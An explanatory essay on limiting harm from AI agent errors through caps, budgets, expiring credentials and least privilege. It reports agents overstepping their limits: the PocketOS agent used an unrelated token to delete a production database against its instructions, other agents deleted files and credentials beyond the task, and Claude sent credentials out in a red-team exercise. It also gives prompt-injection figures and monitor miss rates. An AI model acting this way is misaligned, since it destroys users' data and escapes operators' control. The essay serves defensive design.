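# Limiting the damage of AI errors instead of preventing them

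## Two ways to reduce the harm from AI errors

Operators can reduce the harm from an AI system's mistakes in two ways. Prevention makes harmful actions less likely. Developers can train the model to behave better, give it instructions, run classifiers (programs that sort its actions into acceptable and unacceptable), or ask a person to approve actions beforehand. Damage limiting reduces the harm an action can do, whatever caused it. For example, a shop can train its cashiers to count carefully, which makes errors less likely, or empty the till every hour, which limits losses from both miscounting and theft.

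The choice matters most for agents, which are AI models that act through tools. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a shell (which runs commands on a computer), a database, an email account or a web browser. The model produces only text. A second program, the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results, and it can refuse calls that break a rule. Many tools also need a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. An agent's tools and credentials determine how much it could damage if it failed or if someone misused it. The industry calls this the blast radius.

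An agent's error can be harder to undo than a chatbot's wrong answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that a reader can notice and discard a wrong answer before anything outside the conversation has changed, but nobody can take back a deleted record or a triggered payment by editing the text. If an agent guesses at step two, the later steps also rest on that guess, and typically no log shows that it guessed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an agent that completed its user's task by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such incidents. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agents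 have deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to change the structure of a live database.

### Probability times severity

Both approaches act on the same sum. Let i run over the kinds of error a system can make in one task, let pᵢ be the probability of each and sᵢ the harm it does. Then

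expected harm per task = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … = Σ pᵢsᵢ

Prevention lowers the probabilities of harm (the p's), while damage limiting lowers the severities (the s's). The EU's AI Act uses the same two factors, defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

Suppose an agent issues refunds for a shop. In one task out of 500 it refunds $40 too much, and in one task out of a million it pays $500,000 to the wrong accounts. The first error costs an average of 8 cents per task and the second 50 cents, for a total of 58 cents. Training that halves both probabilities reduces the total to 29 cents. A rule in the payment system that limits payouts to $1,000 per task doesn't affect the common error, but it reduces the average cost of the rare one to a tenth of a cent and the total to about 8 cents. The cap also prevents the shop from losing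 half a million dollars in a single task, which could still happen after the training. If the shop faced only the $40 error, the cap would be useless and only training would help.

Anthropic's engineers divide risk in the same way in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). They report that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of a failure, while the damage a failure could theoretically cause grows with the models' capabilities and access. A year earlier, they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access was routine by the time they wrote.

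They count human approval among the ways to limit damage. It fits better under prevention, because if an approver says yes to a harmful command, the command does as much damage as it would have without the approval step. Permissions are a closer case, but they belong with limiting damage because they work without anyone having to judge the particular action correctly. They also resemble thorough prevention, since an agent without the key to a database cannot damage that database at all.

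### Why prevention leaves a remainder

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in any one task with probability p, independently of its other tasks. It completes one task without such an error with probability 1 − p, and n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 5,000, the chance of at least one error is about 99.3%, and the operator should expect around five errors. A company whose 250 employees each give an agent twenty tasks a day reaches 5,000 tasks in one day. If the agent made errors a tenth as often, the chance of at least one would still be 39%. To reduce it to 1%, the developer would need an error rate of about one in 500,000 tasks, 500 times lower than the original rate.

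Real errors are not independent. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so their mistakes tend to cluster, which makes days without errors more likely but bad days worse. Attackers can also keep trying. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, hoping it will obey them. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in around 5–6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. (The formula for independent attempts, at exactly 0.1% each, would give 9.5%, which is the right order of magnitude.) Longer tasks also create more chances for error. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running work whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused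 internal access to it after seeing failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

The obvious remedy is to have a person approve each risky action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic calls this decline in attention approval fatigue. The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since most prompts were presumably for harmless commands.

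Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August, and it describes a later experiment that provides better evidence. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files may well do better than 13.6%, but this makes it harder to explain why testers caught fewer commands later in a session. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission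 requests, so they can be critical when the question seems worth their time.

In auto mode, a classifier replaces the approver. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. In Anthropic's original tests, the complete classifier let through about 17% of overeager actions, meaning unauthorised steps taken to complete the task, and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

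The 0.4% figure is more reliable than the 17% figure because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls, while the 17% comes from just 52 real overeager actions. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) does not authorise overwriting the code's history. The classifier seems to do far worse when permission is deliberately ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of a stress test built from such cases, gives a miss rate of 81%.

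The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, a much higher share than the people did. Assume that an agent attempts a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks. Over 5,000 tasks, the formula gives a 98.7% chance that at least one attempt gets past a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them. The chance falls to 57% with a classifier that catches 83%, and to 42% with one that catches 89%. The classifier is a large improvement, but the operator still faces close to even odds that at least one dangerous action gets through.

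Newer models have narrowed the gap further, at least for prompt injection. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. This is an excellent result, but even if the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

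### Where the distinction comes from

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty half a century ago. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a "negative" requirement, because a designer could prove that a system met it only by showing that they had anticipated every possible threat. In penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had succeeded every time in getting information they had no right to. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles that tend to reduce "both the number and the seriousness of any flaws", which are the two factors in the sum above. The best known is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs for its current task. They wrote that this primarily "limits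 the damage that can result from an accident or error", and secondarily makes misuse less likely.

In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to stop evils before they occur, with resilience, "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". He argued against relying on anticipation partly because the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to deal with the one it missed. He still wanted some anticipation, and spoke of a balance in which people guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and counter the rest as they come.

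Wildavsky expanded this into a book, *Searching for Safety*, in 1988. According to the publisher's abstract, society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but resilience is usually better. In a 1990 review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short writes that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only where people can predict the change well and also know what to do about it. Short found much of the argument persuasive but called its general conclusion "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous". He objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but paid little attention to who bears them, and that the prospect of a general benefit is little comfort to someone hurt by another person's error. This objection applies directly to AI systems, because an operator may limit its own losses without limiting its customers' losses.

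Damage limiting also differs slightly from resilience. A limit has to be in place before the harm happens, while resilience, in Wildavsky's sense, includes whatever people manage to do afterward and what they learn from it.

The version best known in writing on AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks how people could control a machine far more capable than themselves. Bostrom distinguished capability control from motivation selection. *Capability control method*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, explains that the first restricts what the AI can do and the second what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the main forms of capability control. Boxing limits the AI's contact with the outside world, and stunting limits its abilities or its information. Tripwires shut it down if it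 crosses some boundary in a test. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest.

Bostrom's two categories do not correspond exactly to prevention and damage limiting. He files both boxing and incentives under capability control, but boxing limits damage, while incentives prevent harm by making the AI less inclined to cause it. Requiring a person's approval is also prevention, although it leaves the AI's goals unchanged. Bostrom classifies a control by where it acts on the machine, whereas the sum of probabilities and severities shows how it affects the harm. The effect on harm is more useful to someone who has to set a limit on a deployed system. Bostrom was also thinking of a machine that might defeat its controls. *Superintelligence 13* notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay such a machine while people look for a better solution.

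### The case for each

A limit works regardless of what caused the error. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with what looked like a colleague's routine instructions. The setup steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The classifiers had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic judged that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The company concluded that blocking outgoing transfers, or a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, would have stopped the transfer. Either would work equally well against an honest mistake, an overeager agent, an instruction hidden in a web page, or a model pursuing a goal of its own.

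Limiting the damage also means the operator doesn't have to know p. For a new model in a new task, p is mostly guesswork, and it changes with every update and every new kind of attack. The operator can estimate the worst loss more directly, from the permissions granted, the money in the account and the data within reach. But limits also make the AI less useful. When Claude runs code for users of the claude.ai chat service, it uses a temporary, isolated environment on Anthropic's own servers. Errors there can do minimal damage, but Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot touch the user's files. Prevention leaves such abilities intact, which is a good reason to keep improving it even where limits are available.

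Prevention is essential when even one error would be intolerable. Bostrom (2002) made this argument in *Existential Risks* about disasters that would end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He called the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting damages and learning from experience "unworkable" for such disasters, because nobody would be left in a position to learn. The reasoning also applies to smaller disasters, since nothing can reverse a patient's death or make a published secret secret again. If an agent could cause a loss the operator cannot accept even with the minimum access its task requires, no limit that still allows the task will help, and the operator has to rely on lowering p.

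The repeated-error formula then requires p to stay below roughly d/n if the chance of even one such error over n tasks is to stay below some small figure d. For a 1% chance over a million tasks, p must be below about one error in 100 million. A developer would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model meets this standard, far more than a test of ordinary size includes. An operator who can neither cap the loss nor show that p is small enough can still reduce n, if necessary to zero. Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April 2026, when it judged the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview too large for general release. It expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate later, as defenders hardened critical systems and safeguards matured.

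## Setting a loss limit and capping speed, amount and duration

A loss limit is the largest loss an operator decides in advance to accept from one error or one period of errors. To set one, the operator lists everything the system can reach, estimates the worst loss for each item, and writes down the loss it would accept. If the worst loss is larger than the accepted one, the operator has to add a cap or remove the access.

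Suppose the shop's refund agent can also send emails and edit the order database. The shop's list might look like this:

| Within the agent's reach | Worst loss | Accepted loss | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund account | $500,000, the whole balance | $5,000 a day | At most $5,000 of refunds a day in total |
| Email to 40,000 customers | A false message to every customer | 300 false messages a day | At most 300 emails a day |
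| 40,000 order records | Deletion of every record | 50 records a day | At most 50 deletions a day |
| Customers' card details | Publication of all of them | None | No access |

The second column gives the worst the agent could do with its access, however unlikely. No cap on the agent's use of card details would be low enough, so the shop has to remove that access. The list also includes harm to customers, which might never appear in the shop's own accounts.

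Firms can easily start from their existing safeguards instead of the possible losses. The stockbroker Knight Capital did this in 2011, a year before a software error cost it more than $460 million. Its staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the program that sent orders to the exchanges malfunctioned. When the US securities regulator, the SEC, announced a penalty against the firm, SEC official Daniel Hawke told brokers to imagine each component failing and to ask "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause" (SEC, 2013).

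### How much a system can lose before someone stops it

The worst loss also depends on time. Let a be the largest loss from one action, r the number of actions per second, t₁ the time until someone notices the error, and t₂ the further time until the system stops. One copy of the system can then lose at most a × r × (t₁ + t₂). If the copy also has a total budget B, it cannot lose more than B. With k copies that can fail together,

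maximum loss = k × min(B, a × r × (t₁ + t₂))

If the copies share one budget, their total loss cannot exceed it, however many fail. Twenty agents sharing $1,000 can lose at most $1,000, compared with $20,000 if each has its own $1,000. Without a shared budget, it is safest to set k to the number of copies in use, because they have the same weaknesses and often receive the same faulty update.

A developer reported on Reddit that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered the post, which has since disappeared, and the figures rest on the developer's account alone. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Я щось зламав* (2026), the developer had told the agent to repair and test copies of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last involved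 rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that only point to another location, in this case the live files. While clearing out the folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent also badly damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer could not restore the files from their saved history.

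The agent deleted about 468 live files a second. A person who needed 60 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 28,000 files. With a cap of ten deletions a minute, the same person would have lost ten. Without the cap, they would have had to stop the agent in about a fiftieth of a second to lose so few. The 60-second figure is optimistic, because the developer learned of the deletions from the agent after it had finished.

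The cap would have helped only if it counted deletions. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, traces the deletions to a clean-up script that the agent had written. A harness that counted tool calls might have recorded only one command. To count all 48,218 deletions, the limiter would have to be in the file system or another program that removes the files.

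A low rate, r, also helps little when a single action can do most of the damage. In another incident, an agent erased a company's production database in nine seconds with one call. In such cases, the operator has to reduce a, the loss per action.

### Rates, budgets, expiry dates and halts

Operators have four main instruments, and each reduces a different part of the formula.

A rate limit reduces r. If the limit is ten deletions a minute and the limiter resets its count at the start of every minute, an agent can make ten deletions in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. A limiter that counts deletions over the previous 60 seconds avoids this. Neither kind limits the total. An agent left unwatched overnight for twelve hours can delete 7,200 files at ten a minute.

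A budget sets B directly, and it limits the loss even if nobody notices the error. It can apply to money, deletions, emails, computing time or anything else a program can count.

Credentials that expire limit how long an error can continue. If an agent's credential stops working after fifteen minutes, an unnoticed error that deletes ten files a minute can remove at most 150 files. The limit only works if a person or a separate program issues the next credential, since an agent that can renew its own has no effective time limit.

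An automatic halt shortens both t₁ and t₂. A program monitors some measurement and stops the system when that measurement crosses a threshold. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the government site Investor.gov, describes the halts used in US stock markets. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. (After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% halt applies.) Individual stocks have a price band around their average over the previous five minutes, and if a stock's price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. These halts respond to price changes whatever the cause, so nobody has to diagnose it first. But they protect the market as a whole, and one firm can lose a large sum before prices move far enough to trigger them.

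### Small errors that add up

Knight Capital had several of these controls in some form. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why they did not help. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

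When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. Over 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. That is about 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares and a loss of about $115 each. A cap on the size of single orders would have blocked very few of them. Knight did cap each order's price at 9.5% from the best current quote, but the prices were not the problem, and the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

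Knight had something like a loss limit. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which is the combined value of the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. But no program enforced the limit, and Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, on which it lost roughly 7%. At the same rate, an enforced limit would have kept the loss to around $140,000.

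Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, so Knight lost most of its money in t₂, the time it took to stop. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well, raising k in the formula from one towards eight.

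Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether others could send erroneous orders. An enforced limit on the whole firm's exposure would have covered the router too, without anyone having to foresee the fault in Power Peg.

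Boeing's MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, failed even though it always stayed within a limit on each action. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. One activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, although Boeing had assumed 0.6 in its original safety analysis. If the pilots countered the movement with the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds after they released the switches, it could activate again and move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. Two activations without a correction could move the stabiliser to or near the end of its travel.

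In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than twenty times on Lion Air Flight 610 before the aircraft crashed. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would undo each one before the next. The limit therefore depended on the pilots' performance, much as Knight's position limit depended on someone watching a screen. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and activates only once for each episode of high readings. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

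A cap therefore has to cover the cumulative effect of a system's actions. The count must continue through resets and new sessions, and it must include every copy of the system. The shop's limit of $1,000 applies to each refund task separately, so 500 tasks could still empty an account of $500,000. The count should also include actions that are under way. Knight's position limits ignored orders that it had sent but the exchanges had not yet completed, so even an automatic check against those limits would have been late.

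US law already required most of this when Knight failed. The market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset total. Brokers must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either singly or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. The rule puts these financial controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control. Compliance is still uneven. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access Rule* that it has found firms that rely on several separate controls without considering them together, and others that exempt certain types of order from their checks.

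### What payment schemes for agents enforce

Payment companies are now writing similar limits for agents that shop while the user is away. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for online authentication. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The user approves these conditions on a screen that no language model controls, which creates a signed record called a mandate. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a second mandate for that purchase. The company that supplies the card details must then check the purchase against the user's conditions before it releases anything the agent can pay with. In some cases the card network also checks the purchase against those conditions.

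AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so an agent cannot persuade it to make an exception. It also recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including the permitted merchants, a range for each payment and a total budget if the agent may use the mandate repeatedly.

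Version 0.2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies read this field differently, the cap could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Mastercard developed a related scheme with Google called Verifiable Intent, which Fourez (2026) introduced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. A draft that an individual contributor submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, lists the scheme's payment limits as allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. The specification is public, but in March 2026 Mastercard was still some months from integrating it into its own service for agents, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

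The budget is the most valuable of these limits and the hardest to enforce. A program can check the size of one payment on its own, but to enforce a budget it has to track every earlier payment under the same mandate. FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' actions before they go through, accepts AP2 mandates and records their budget and reuse limits. According to its documentation, it does not yet enforce those two limits but is planned to. For now, an agent with a reusable mandate and a $100 maximum per payment could pass this check fifty times and spend $5,000, unless another company in the chain tracked the total.

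AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting a mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt has been rejected. As written, this rule applies to the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. It becomes a real limit only if the companies checking the mandate keep their own record of its use.

Changing a budget can also erase the record of what has already been spent. The payments company Dakota explains in its documentation that customers used to change a spending limit by cancelling the old mandate and creating a new one, which unintentionally gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now carries the spending over. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left. Under the old method it would have had 20,000, for a possible total of 29,000 in the month. MCAS had the same fault, because it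 regained its full authority after each reset.

These documents show what the schemes are designed to enforce but give no figures for how often the limits have stopped a mistaken purchase. An operator choosing a payment service should ask which company counts the total and test whether many small payments can exceed the budget.

### Insuring the remaining loss

Even when a cap is enforced, someone must pay for the losses it allows, and operators can expect limited help from the model's supplier. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A firm that pays $200 a month could normally recover no more than $2,400, however much damage the agent caused.

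One proposal is a form of insurance in which the agent's provider deposits money to back specific promises. A provider might promise that the agent will make no payment above a certain amount or will stay below a total number of actions. The harness records the agent's tool calls, and a user who finds a broken promise files a claim. An independent verifier then runs a program over the record, and if it confirms the violation, the user receives a fixed payout from the deposit. Caps on amounts and counts suit the scheme well because the promises have to be precise enough for a program to check. The scheme is a research prototype that its designers tested with 16 claims, so it shows what an insurer could require rather than current practice.

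In tests on recorded agent runs, the prototype detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. The prototype also raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without violations. Detection rates varied widely between tests. The prototype caught over 90% of successful prompt injections in one set of tests, but in customer-service tests it caught fewer than 20% of the violating runs before the software change and around 60% after it. When an agent uses a shell, the prototype can check that the user approved a command but not what the command then did. Even with a promise about deletions in place, it might therefore have missed the clean-up script that removed 48,218 files.

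The deposit is limited, so it can run out when many copies of an agent fail together. In one of the paper's examples, a provider deposits 1 ETH (a unit of cryptocurrency) and promises to pay 0.1 ETH per violation, which covers ten claims. If a faulty update made the agent commit the same violation against a thousand users in one day, the other 990 would have to wait for the provider to add money. Insurance also changes who bears the harm without directly reducing it. It could reduce harm indirectly, since anyone who has to pay for an agent's errors has a reason to insist on caps.

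### What caps cost

Caps also stop legitimate bursts of work. InternetUA reports that the agent in the September incident deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to delete roughly 7,300. At ten deletions a minute, those 7,300 would have taken more than twelve hours, and a developer in a hurry would probably have switched the cap off. A budget of 7,500 deletions would have let the job finish at full speed, but if the agent had reached the live files first, it could have deleted 7,500 of those. That is still far fewer than the 48,218 live files it did delete, and a budget below about 7,300 would have stopped the job before it was finished.

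A more specific cap works better. The developer could have allowed unlimited deletions in the test folder and ten in the live project. The limiter would have to find each file's real location before counting it, or it would repeat the agent's mistake of treating the junctions as ordinary folders. In general, the more directly a cap measures harm, the less it interferes with ordinary work.

Brokers have long dealt with customers who need a higher limit for a few hours. FINRA recommends a set process for requesting, approving and documenting a temporary increase, and then restoring the original limit. It has found that some firms fail to restore the limit, so an operator who raises an agent's limit can give the increase an expiry time when granting it. The agent should not be able to raise its own limit.

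FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which reject an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until a staff member reviews and releases it. Less work is lost with soft blocks, but they again rely on a human approver, and approvers in Anthropic's experiment usually let the dangerous command through. Soft blocks are likely to work better if they are rare, so their threshold should be above the system's normal range of activity, with a hard block at the accepted loss.

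Halting one system can also harm others that depend on it. On August 24, 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening, and safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the stocks held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the funds' prices fell rapidly because so many of the underlying stocks were not trading, which set off further halts. The SEC counted 1,278 halts in all, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* interprets the SEC's preliminary study as showing that trading rules and opening procedures made the volatility worse.

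The halts cannot explain everything that happened that morning. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply, although all Nasdaq stocks had opened on schedule, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. The episode is still a good reason to check what else relies on a system before giving it an automatic stop. The operator also needs to know what state the system will be in when it stops. A shop can suspend refunds for an hour with little harm, but a self-driving car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

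## Granting only the permissions a task needs

Limiting an agent's permissions is the usual way to reduce the largest loss one action can cause, because the agent can only take actions it has permission for. An operator can apply the rule of least privilege to the agent's list of tools, the steps of the task, the details of each call, the data that comes back, and any sub-agents.

### Where operators can narrow an agent's authority

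Suppose the shop's agent has to answer a complaint that order 1041 is late. The harness gives the model a description of each tool it may call, and the shop can leave out tools that complaints never require, such as one that deletes orders. This is easy to set up but crude. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that chose the tools for each task in advance. The filter either blocked a tool completely, so legitimate tasks failed, or allowed it completely, so attacks succeeded.

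The agent also doesn't need every tool at every step. It has to read the order before it can decide on a refund, so the harness can withhold the refund tool until the agent has read the order and remove it after the refund is paid.

A more precise rule limits the arguments, which are the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool. The shop can allow refunds only for order 1041, and only up to its price. Without such rules, a permission that the task needs can still allow a serious mistake. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the agents also deleted an old file containing a backup of credentials, although the task required permission to delete only the two rubbish files.

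Operators can limit what a tool returns. An agent can answer a question about someone's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) uses this example to show how an agent can succeed at a task while reaching far more data than it needs. A shop's order tool could return the delivery status without the customer's card details, so the agent couldn't leak them.

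Some agents delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. If a sub-agent inherits all of the main agent's permissions, one that only needs to look up parcels can also issue refunds. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, an addition to a coding agent's harness that avoids this. The model predicts which permissions the whole task will need before it sees any files or tool results. The harness checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit. Whenever the main agent delegates work, it must request specific permissions for the sub-agent within that limit.

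### Borrowed access and the confused deputy

Many agents use their user's access. A coding agent on a developer's computer can often read the same files, keys and saved logins as the developer. This needs no setup, but it gives the agent every permission the developer has collected, even though the task may need only two.

An agent can be given a short-lived credential for one task, which names the services and operations the task needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly advises starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). The expiry date matters because agents tend to keep permissions after they stop needing them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and removing the authority when the work is over. For example,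 a shop may authorise every refund correctly and still leave its agent with permission to issue refunds after the task is finished.

Broad access also lets outsiders use the agent's authority. Suppose the customer adds a line to the complaint telling the agent to refund order 2077 to a new card. The customer has no access to the payment system, but the agent does. If the agent obeys, the payment system receives a valid credential and issues the refund. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses authority granted by one party on behalf of another who has none.

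Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which also contains text written by strangers. They argue that a valid credential is therefore not enough, and that someone must check whose authority each call uses and for which task. Developers often omit this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several frameworks for building agents, which found that by default they controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorise individual calls. Under such a framework, the refund for order 2077 would go through because the agent is allowed to issue refunds. A credential that works only for order 1041 would stop it, even if the customer had completely misled the agent.

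### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. Jer Crane, the founder, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. It erased the production database and the volume's backups, which Railway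 kept in the same place.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

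The founder, Crane, and the hosting provider, Railway, disagree about the token. Crane says he created it only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could delete data. In his words, "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving the company's response in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had account-wide access, the broadest of four levels, and that PocketOS could have used a narrower one. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

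Both accounts may be largely right. Railway did offer three narrower levels of token, but two of them limit where a token works, to one workspace or one project. Only the third, which Railway designed for outside applications, is described as having detailed permissions. Nothing in the statement suggests that Crane could easily have created an ordinary token that could only manage domains.

If the token had lacked permission to delete volumes, Railway would have refused the command, whatever the agent had guessed, and the token could still have managed domains. Restricting the token to the staging environment might also have prevented the loss, but this is less certain. The token probably needed access to production to manage the company's public domains, and if the two environments shared the volume, a staging token might have been able to delete it.

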